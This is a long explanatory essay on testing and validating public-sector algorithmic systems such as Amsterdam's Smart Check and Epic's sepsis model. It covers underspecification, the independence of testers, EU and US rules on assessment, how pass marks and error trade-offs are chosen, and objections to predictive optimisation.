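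The alert thresholds did not carry over so easily. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

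### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Amsterdam's threshold and Epic's labels are mismatches between the training data and the task, so any model trained the same way would probably share them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different cause of failure. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The developers get one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and it may behave quite differently from the others when conditions change.

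One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.5 and D is 3.33. Both pairs of values fit the early data perfectly, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 9% with the second. More data from the same early weeks would not show which pair is right.

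D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem in larger models by training each one several times, changing little except the random numbers used. They confirmed that the copies scored similarly on ordinary test data, then gave them harder tests. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

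They also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, using three network designs. When they altered the recorded times of day and removed some blood tests, the versions got worse by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in the random numbers used in training changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. For one skin type, accuracy varied between copies of the model by more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but the researchers call this result exploratory.

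Suppose the benefits office trains two copies of version 3, and both find 60% of the errors in last year's applications. One copy relies mainly on rent and the other on household size, which usually rise together. When the government changes the rules on housing costs, only the copy that relies on rent gets worse. The office could not have known from the January test which copy to choose. If it had also tested both copies on applications altered to raise the rent but keep household size the same, it would at least have seen that they differ.

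The office could also keep several copies and send the cases on which they disagree to a caseworker. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that a group of medical models that can decline to answer makes fewer arbitrary predictions and is more accurate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that such disagreement is a suitable measure of it. But copies can agree and still be wrong. Copies of Smart Check trained on the same unusual mix of cases would all have tended to score live applications too high.

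Nobody has shown that underspecification caused the reversal in Amsterdam. Smart Check was much simpler than a neural network, but simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple linear models to predict eye pressure from genes, and a model's performance on British people was only weakly related to its performance on others. Amsterdam could have investigated this by retraining Smart Check many times and comparing the results on the pilot's applications. When the city later reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test cases.

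### Two readings of Amsterdam

A defender of the city can say that the staged trial worked, since the re-investigation exposed serious bias before it could hurt anyone and the pilot exposed more after nearly 1,600 applications. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to find out whether the model would work rather than insist that it must. Many governments have discovered such faults only after years of use. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, an algorithm helped select families for investigation, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused over six years.

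Critics can argue that the earlier tests failed, because the city relied on them to declare the model fairer and better than its staff. Deloitte and several public bodies had also approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

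The critics are right about the excess of investigations. The city knew that its training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than it would meet in practice. It could have corrected the threshold with simple arithmetic, or counted the flags in a shadow run on an ordinary month's applications, without putting applicants through real investigations.

The defence is stronger on bias, because reweighting had removed most of the measured difference by nationality and the city could not have calculated beforehand that the difference would return in the opposite direction. Finding that out required testing on new applications, although the city could have had investigators re-examine the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants, as it had done before.

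De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, roughly the time the city would have needed to establish whether the gap between women and men was real. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had measured the caseworkers' own bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

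## Does independence change the findings?

Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check through its own pilot, after Deloitte, an outside consultancy, had approved the project. But outside researchers found weaknesses in Epic's first sepsis model that the company's tests had missed. An office deciding whether to pay for an outside test needs to know how often outsiders find something that insiders would miss. It also needs to decide who counts as an outsider, because a tester can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others.

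### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE (2005), the engineers' association, separates three kinds of independence in its standard 1012 for checking software. Technical independence means that testers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or at least check any tools they share with the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the tests, chooses what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the test budget, so it can't divert the money when the project runs late. These definitions come from the 2004 edition, and IEEE (2025) has since published a newer one, but *SWE-141*, NASA's rule for its most critical projects, uses the same three kinds.

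IEEE grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. The grades for internal teams come directly from IEEE, and those in the other rows of this table come from applying its definitions to testers a public office might encounter.

| Tester | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation team inside the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
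| Assessor hired by the developer | Rigorous, if it uses its own staff and test cases | Conditional, because the developer writes the contract | Minimal |
| National laboratory working for a ministry | Rigorous | Rigorous towards the developer, conditional towards the ministry | Rigorous towards the developer, conditional towards the ministry |
| Journalists | Conditional, if the office has to run their tests for them | Rigorous | Rigorous |

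NPL had no stake in the face-matching software it tested, but the Home Office commissioned the work and the public waited over a year for the results. The journalists who examined Smart Check were not accountable to anyone in Amsterdam, but they depended on the city to run their analysis.

IEEE's definitions concern independence from the developer, but in public decisions the buyer often wants the system to pass too. A benefits office that bought its model could pay for the tests itself and meet IEEE's definition of financial independence, even if its director had promised ministers savings. The National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* quotes a stricter definition that NASA's safety office used in 1992. That definition required the tester to be neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software.

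### Who tests violence-risk tools

The best quantitative evidence on whether independence matters comes from studies of tools that estimate whether a prisoner or psychiatric patient will be violent. Clinicians and officials use these tools when deciding on detention and release. The tools are scoring schemes that people fill in, not machine-learning systems, but their designers have reasons to want good results because they may sell manuals, run training courses or appear as expert witnesses.

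Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies of the nine most commonly used tools. They found 251 eligible studies and obtained the counts they needed for 83 of them, many directly from the researchers. These 83 studies covered 104 samples and 30,165 people, of whom 31% offended during an average follow-up of about four and a half years. Ten of the studies, covering 12 samples, had a designer of the tool as an author.

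The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR):

DOR = odds that the tool flags someone who later offends / odds that it flags someone who doesn't

A tool that predicts no better than chance has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1. When the researchers counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged, the DOR was 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the other studies (2.45 to 3.88).

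Doubling the DOR doesn't double a tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool flags 40% of the people who don't go on to offend. With a DOR of 3.08 it would flag 67% of those who do, and with a DOR of 6.22 it would flag 81%. The share of flagged people who go on to offend would hardly change, at 43% and 47% if the offending rate were the same as in these studies. But among 1,000 people, the tool would miss about 101 future offenders with the lower DOR and 60 with the higher one, which is a large difference for a parole board that relies on a "low risk" rating.

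The size of the effect is very uncertain. A regression confirmed the gap (p = 0.02), but the margin of error for the designers' DOR ran from 1.1 to 4.6 times the independent one. When the researchers counted only people rated high risk as flagged, they found no clear effect (p = 0.31). That result is weak evidence against an effect, because its margin of error ran from about 0.7 to 2.8 times.

The gap could also have causes other than bias. Singh and colleagues suggest that designers may train their raters better and keep them closer to the manual. Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, or test a tool on the kind of people they built it for. Adjusting for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the sample made the estimated effect slightly larger but less certain (p = 0.08), so those differences probably don't explain the gap. Better training is harder to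 rule out, since rater training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples.

The mix of tools is another possible cause. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 tested three tools that none of the designers' studies covered, and 21 of those tested a personality measure not designed to predict violence. No tool had more than three studies by its designers, which was too few to compare results tool by tool, so the researchers compared broad types instead. Among tools that use a fixed formula, the designers' DOR was 2.1 times the independent one, and among tools that guide a clinician's judgement it was 1.7 times. Neither gap was significant by itself, but their similarity suggests that the balance between the two types doesn't explain the overall result.

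Earlier reviews had disagreed. One covered three tools and found that scores correlated with outcomes at 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. The designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and found no real difference, as did a master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues object that neither supported its conclusion with a formal test of the difference. Both reviews that found no effect came from designers or their student, which is awkward, but three reviews are too few to show a pattern.

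An office can use this result without knowing its cause. Even if designers get better figures because they supervise the raters closely, the office should expect something nearer the independent figure, since its own staff will work without that supervision. But it does need to know who ran each study, and the literature reported this poorly. Twenty-five of the studies had a designer or translator of the tool as an author, and none disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare conflicts.

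### Outside tests of AI systems

For AI systems, I found individual cases but no comparison on this scale. Epic's two models are the most useful cases, because outsiders contradicted the company's figures for the first and broadly confirmed them for the second. Much of the disagreement over the first came from the Michigan researchers' choice to use their own definition of sepsis. A team with no ties to Epic would probably have confirmed the company's figure if it had accepted the company's definition.

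Outside testers also disagree with each other. NPL and the Cambridge researchers got very different recognition rates for the Essex facial recognition system at the same threshold, but they tested it with different people, cameras and places. An office that finds a similar gap between a supplier's figure and an outsider's should compare the test conditions before treating the gap as proof of bias.

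Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors. It includes interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric for judging the system and how its developers built it. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and report that it identified problems particular to each. But no internal team assessed the same two systems, so the trial can't show what the outsiders added. The researchers were also testing their own procedure, and call their evidence early.

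Engineers have longer experience of independent checks but tend to describe it without figures. US Air Force representatives told the committee behind the National Academies report that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked. They also believed that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful. NASA similarly reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Space Shuttle and the space station long after they entered service. Both organisations run such programmes, so they have some interest in judging them favourably.

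A public office could get better evidence at modest cost by having its own team and an outside team test the same frozen version of a system on the same 500 applications. Neither team would see the other's work, and the office would then compare the errors each team found and the answers each treated as correct.

### What an outsider needs to see

Independence is of little use to a tester who can't see the system. As Kim and colleagues note, internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while external ones may lack critical data. Each further kind of access makes different faults visible:

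| Access | What the tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Vague claims, missing tests, a badly chosen target | Whether the reported results are true |
| The exact version, to run on the tester's own cases | Error rates, and whether changing one answer changes the score | Faults that the chosen cases don't trigger |
| Live thresholds, logs and outcomes | How many people the system flags, from which groups, and what staff do next | Errors among people whom nobody investigated |
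| Training data and labels | An unrepresentative mix of cases, or labels that repeat past bias | How the system behaves on new kinds of case |
| The model's internals | Whether a property holds for every input, and whether retrained copies behave differently | Whether what applicants report is true |

For a language model, "the exact version" includes the instructions and settings as well as the model's name. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight reasonable set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. A rule that sent low-scoring answers to a human reviewer would have sent 0.9% of all answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another, though part of that range may come from how the program extracted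 the scores. An outsider who tested a slightly different set-up could confirm the supplier's accuracy figure and still be wrong about which people the system affects.

The tester also needs a list of the cases the developer left out. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. The tester needs logs as well, because rerunning a system may not reproduce what it did. Over five runs with identical settings, the label changed at least once for 5.4% of the questions. To find out why the benefits office investigated a particular applicant, a tester would need the record of how the language model read her letter at the time.

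Suppliers don't always cooperate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), written for US banks, acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys. IEEE lists some workarounds and their weaknesses. For example, testers can feed the software test inputs, but this misses faults that don't show in the outputs. They can study the software's record with earlier users, but those users may have worked in different conditions. They can also review the developer's own test results, but that review is not fully independent. A public office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to write in the tester's access.

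### The case for insiders

People who built or run a system know where it is likely to fail. An outsider might take weeks to discover that one branch of a benefits office scans its forms upside down, which any caseworker there already knows. IEEE accepts that an internal team makes sense when this knowledge is worth more than objectivity, and the National Academies Press report adds that using one saves time and money.

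Internal testers also get their findings to developers faster. The Air Force found that the further a test team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. If an outside body takes six months to report on version 3, the office may already be using version 4.

Independent testers are expensive, and there may not be enough of them. NASA requires independent checks for human spaceflight, for projects costing over $1 billion and for some cheaper ones. If its central programme can't afford to check a qualifying project, the project has to pay for the check itself or obtain a waiver. A town council would find it even harder to get its systems checked independently.

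An outside tester paid by the developer can also have a reason to be lenient if it hopes for next year's contract, much like an employee who hopes for promotion. It helps if somebody else picks the tester, even if the developer pays. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, does this for some systems that need outside assessment and fall under the EU's AI Office. The provider pays the assessor, but the European Commission assigns the work and can take it away if the assessor does it badly.

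These are good reasons to use insiders, but an office can still leave some decisions to outsiders. IEEE describes an "integrated" arrangement in which testers with their own managers and budget work beside the developers, giving up some technical independence for speed. The benefits office could have its own staff run most of the tests while an outsider draws the sample, rechecks a random part of the correct answers and controls the final report. This would keep costs down and give the outsider control over the kind of choice that changed the findings on Epic's first model.

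### Who has to test under current rules

Few general rules for high-stakes systems require a tester from outside the organisation.

| Rule | Who tests or reviews | Must they be outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The provider | No |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | The provider or an outside body | Only if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency, with an internal reviewer | No |
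| Canadian federal departments | The department, with peer reviewers | Not necessarily |
| Large US banks | The bank's validators or a contractor | No |

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of listed high-risk systems other than biometric ones assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. This includes systems that decide eligibility for benefits. Yorke points out that a public authority can count as the provider if it puts a system into service under its own name. An office that built its own model could therefore be its developer, user and assessor. When the rules require an outside assessor for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority assesses them. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough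 qualified assessors.

The 2026 amendment left self-assessment in place and postponed the duties. For the listed uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union says it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it. Someone who didn't help develop the system must also review the impact assessment, but that person can work for the same agency. If the agency can't see the code or data, it must test the system another way, such as by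 submitting queries and observing the answers.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires peer review for all but the lowest, with more expert scrutiny at the highest. Departments must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launching a system. The reviewer may be an academic or a paid contractor, but may also be another government expert, and the review need not include new tests.

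US banks have the longest experience of this kind of rule. In 2011 their regulators introduced "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. Validators needed an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence that the developers had to respond. In general, the regulators wanted validators to have no stake in whether the model passed.

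The April 2026 guidance replaced that text but kept the term "effective challenge", which still calls for expertise, the standing to bring about change, and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". The regulators now add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. They are right that a separate department can do careless work, but a supervisor can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review. A validator who reports to the model's developer may also lack the standing that the guidance still expects.

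The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from its principles, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that generative AI and AI agents are out of scope because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. A bank that, like the benefits office, used a language model to read letters and a conventional model to score the results would therefore have guidance on validating the scoring model but not the language model.

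## Who decides what result is good enough?

Even a fully independent validator needs a pass mark, and the organisation that wants to use the system often chooses it. It may also choose what to measure. These choices can determine whether the system passes. In Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o, for example, the same classifier would pass on some reasonable measures and fail on others.

### One classifier, several verdicts

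The 1,200 questions to prime ministers date from 1997 to 2008, and human coders had already assigned each one to a policy topic. Yorke counted a label from GPT-4o as accurate if it matched the coders' label. The eight set-ups differed in small ways, such as whether the prompt included examples, a request for reasoning or a mention of the historical period.

Suppose a government department wants to use these labels to report what MPs ask about. The UK testing framework gives an illustrative pass mark, which is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If the department adopts 80% and treats a match with the coders as acceptable, its verdict on Yorke's default set-up depends on what it counts:

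| What the department counts | Result | Verdict at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels, all questions | 69.6% | Fail |
| Accurate labels, only questions on which all eight set-ups agree | 79.0% | Narrow fail |
| Accurate labels, only answers that the review rule doesn't send to a human | 83.6% | Pass |
| Questions that keep the same label in five identical runs | 94.6% | Pass |
| Questions that keep the same label in all eight set-ups | 75.7% | Fail |

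No difference in accuracy between the eight set-ups was statistically significant, but the set-ups disagreed on 291 questions. On 215 of these, some set-ups matched the coders and others didn't, but overall accuracy stayed similar because each set-up matched the coders on some questions that another got wrong. If the benefits office chose between such set-ups on accuracy alone, it would also be unknowingly choosing which applicants to investigate.

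Dropping the disputed questions leaves 908, and the shared label matched the coders' on 717 of those, or 79.0%. With a pass mark of 75%, the department could have turned a fail into a pass by dropping them. The exclusions are also uneven across topics. They remove half of the questions about public lands, where 440 of the 480 labels from the eight set-ups differed from the coders'.

The review rule sends an answer to a human if its score is below 0.99. Under the default set-up, it flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest were much more accurate than average. Under a set-up that used a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all answers. A manager who wanted to save reviewers' time would prefer the second set-up, even though it sends very few of the wrong answers to a human.

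Whether a result is good enough can depend on the purpose of the report. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, but the top two swapped places under three of them. The labels are good enough to identify the five main topics, but not to determine which was the most common.

Yorke's study covers one task and one older model. It began with 17 set-ups, but usable labels and scores survive for only eight. Yorke lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted. The repeated runs were done about five months later, so some of the disagreement between set-ups and repeats may reflect changes to the model. The scores may come from a point before the model has settled on its answer, especially when it reasons first. The coders can also be wrong; they filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, as did five set-ups, while three chose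 social welfare. Nobody reviewed the flagged answers or used the labels in a real decision. The benefits office should expect different percentages, but it would still have to choose what to count.

### What the rules leave open

Yorke then examined 37 documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, to see what they require. Under both sets of documents, organisations should test AI before use, monitor it and test it again after changes. The documents mostly leave the choice of measures and pass marks to the developer or the public body. The UK government's AI Playbook, for example, recommends objective measures but doesn't prescribe a specific one. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much. The passages Yorke cites don't cover the effect of dropping disputed cases, and the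 UK documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check.

An AI assistant helped code the documents. Yorke checked every entry but reports no comparison with a second coder. The documents can't show what public bodies do in practice, and the set doesn't include national guidance from EU countries.

The EU AI Act is the strictest of these texts on pass marks. Article 9(8), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result, but it can choose a low one at the start. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides.

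*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure. Providers must declare their system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. A benefits office that built its own model could therefore choose the metric, set the passing score, run the test and declare the result. A supervisory authority could challenge the choice, and the Act allows authorities to order a system's withdrawal, but the authority would have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

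### The missing European standards

Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested and then approved, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, until 31 August 2025 to draft standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. It replaced a 2023 request on which work was already behind schedule.

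They missed the new deadline too. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July summary from Luxembourg, lists no general standard on accuracy or robustness among the main European ones published. The first standard to gain legal effect under the Act was EN 18286, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not address how often its system may be wrong. A draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

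The accuracy standard is much further behind. An earlier plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, DIN. DIN records that a separate project on accuracy began only on 4 August 2026, almost a year after the Commission's deadline. The standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to include a pass mark for benefits investigations.

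The *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that standards might be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for each high-risk system. It recommended that standards instead set rules for choosing them, so that providers could show their choices were appropriate. This would be a real improvement because the office would have to defend its 60%, though it would still choose the number.

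Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominate the writing of standards and that the experts' affiliations are secret. In its reply, the European Commission described standardisation as private and "market driven". Its officials attend meetings and review the results, but they don't draft the text. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but admitted that it held no official figures. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. Applicants have some representation through consumer groups and trade unions, but they can't easily find out who argued for a lenient rule.

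### Weighing needless investigations against missed errors

A pass mark also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose the benefits office decides that catching one serious error is worth r needless investigations. If an application has a probability p of containing an error, investigating it is worthwhile when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + r)

The table applies this rule to the five score groups used earlier to check the model's calibration, with each group's actual error rate as its risk.

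| One caught error is worth | Investigate above a risk of | People investigated | Errors found | Errors missed | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless investigation | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 2 needless investigations | 33% | 2,000 | 900 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 5 needless investigations | 17% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 20 needless investigations | 4.8% | 15,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 13,000 |

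The model is the same in every row. The office's criterion of 60% recall and 30% precision matches the third row, which is the best choice only for someone who thinks catching one error is worth between 4 and 19 needless investigations. Someone who thinks it is worth only two would conclude that a model with exactly those results does more harm than good, because the office would carry out 3,500 needless investigations to catch 1,500 errors, and catching that many errors would justify only 3,000.

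No test can determine the right value of r. A finance minister may think mainly of the money lost, while an applicant whose payments stop during an investigation may worry about paying her rent. The right value also varies from case to case, because some errors cost the public £50 and others £5,000. Somebody other than the testers therefore has to decide how to weigh the mistakes. Amsterdam made a similar judgement when it chose which measure of unfairness to equalise.

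### Local discretion or a fixed mark

The case for letting each office decide is that tasks differ. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined two checklists for governments that buy AI. It found that monitoring a system is fairly easy once somebody has specified a metric, but the right metrics depend on the application, and questions such as fairness and privacy need input from outside computer science. Yorke also accepts that knowledge of the task can justify discretion, provided organisations explain how they used it.

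A single legal minimum could work badly even for similar tasks. Suppose a law required 30% precision from every model that selects benefit applications for investigation. In an office where 25% of applications contain errors, random selection would achieve 25% precision, so a model only slightly better than chance could pass. If only 1% of applications contained errors, a model with 20% precision would fail despite being 20 times better than random selection.

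The case against discretion is that people who want a system to pass shouldn't set the pass mark. If the office's director has promised savings, she has a reason to set r high, and the applicants who suffer the consequences have no say. An outside limit also helps honest officials resist pressure. NPL judged Corsight against a police guideline of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. That limit is open to dispute, but neither the supplier nor Essex Police invented it for the test.

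The two positions can be combined. A legislature or regulator could decide which harms an office must count, limit the most serious ones and require approval from someone who doesn't benefit if the system passes. For the benefits office, it might cap the share of applicants who lose payments during a needless investigation. The office could then set the recall and precision it requires for its own caseload and publish them, with its value of r, before the test.

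Yorke proposes a short record to support this kind of scrutiny. It would list the intended use, the exact version, the cases tested and excluded, the results, the review rule and who is responsible for acting on problems. Yorke hasn't tested whether such records improve decisions, but the records would at least make it harder to report 79% without mentioning the questions left out.

### Objections that accuracy can't answer

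Some critics think that even a high score wouldn't by itself justify using a system. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and studied eight in detail.

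The paper's opening example is an imaginary US state that replaces the minimum driving age with a model that predicts accident risk. The model cuts accidents at first. But neighbourhood predicts risk, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and those who pass decide they are safe drivers and take more risks.

Wang and colleagues make seven objections to such systems. The last column of the table compares each objection with the kinds of test described so far, and is not from their paper.

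| Objection | Example | Would an accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely | No, it takes a trial of the decision |
| The data measure the wrong thing | Health costs stand in for health needs | Only if testers use another outcome |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Yes, with local cases |
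| Nobody can predict some outcomes well | Epic's first sepsis model fell well short of its advertised accuracy | Yes |
| Statistical fixes don't remove unequal treatment | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of a similar one for racial bias | Partly, with results for each group |
| People can't contest the decision | Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud often couldn't get incorrect data put right | No |
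| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young | Not before launch |

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show why a system isn't harmful, instead of campaigners having to prove that it is. Their February 2023 draft called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the paper published in 2024 made the narrower and more defensible claim that the systems "fail on their own terms", meaning that they don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. The researchers chose the eight systems for their importance, and some of the evidence is partial, so the study shows that these faults recur but not how common they are.

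The benefits office's model falls just outside the definition, because it estimates whether an application already contains an error rather than what the applicant will do later. Wang and colleagues expect their criticisms to apply more strongly the closer a system is to the definition, and several clearly apply here. Even if the model has 90% recall, applicants may learn which answers trigger an investigation, and they may be unable to challenge a score.

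### Human decisions as the comparison

The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and people make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam returned to using caseworkers, who often prompted needless investigations and had biases of their own.

An office has to compare its model with its own staff on the same applications, because the fact that people make mistakes doesn't show that a model would do better. In the first year of the Dane County trial, always following the PSA's recommendation would have produced worse bail decisions than the commissioner's own.

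Such a comparison can sometimes avoid the argument about r. If caseworkers investigated 5,000 people and found 1,200 errors, while the model found 1,500 among the same number, the model would be better on both counts because it would find 300 more errors and cause 300 fewer needless investigations. If caseworkers investigated 3,000 people and found 1,100 errors, the model would find 400 more errors but cause 1,600 more needless investigations. It would then be better only if catching one error mattered more than avoiding four needless investigations.

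Wang and colleagues add that a simple formula people can work out by hand is another alternative to a complex model, besides unaided judgement. They cite research in which such formulas were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. The office could include one in its trial, such as a formula that gives points for a recent move, irregular earnings and a missing payslip. If it found nearly as many errors as the complex model, the office would have little reason to use anything more complicated, and applicants could check their own points.

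The reply is weakest on the right to contest a decision. A caseworker's bad habit affects only her own cases, while a fault in the model can affect all 50,000 applicants, so people need a way to see and correct the facts behind a score. Making fewer errors than the caseworkers doesn't provide this, so the office would have to set it up separately and pay staff to hear appeals before it could fairly claim that the model saves money.
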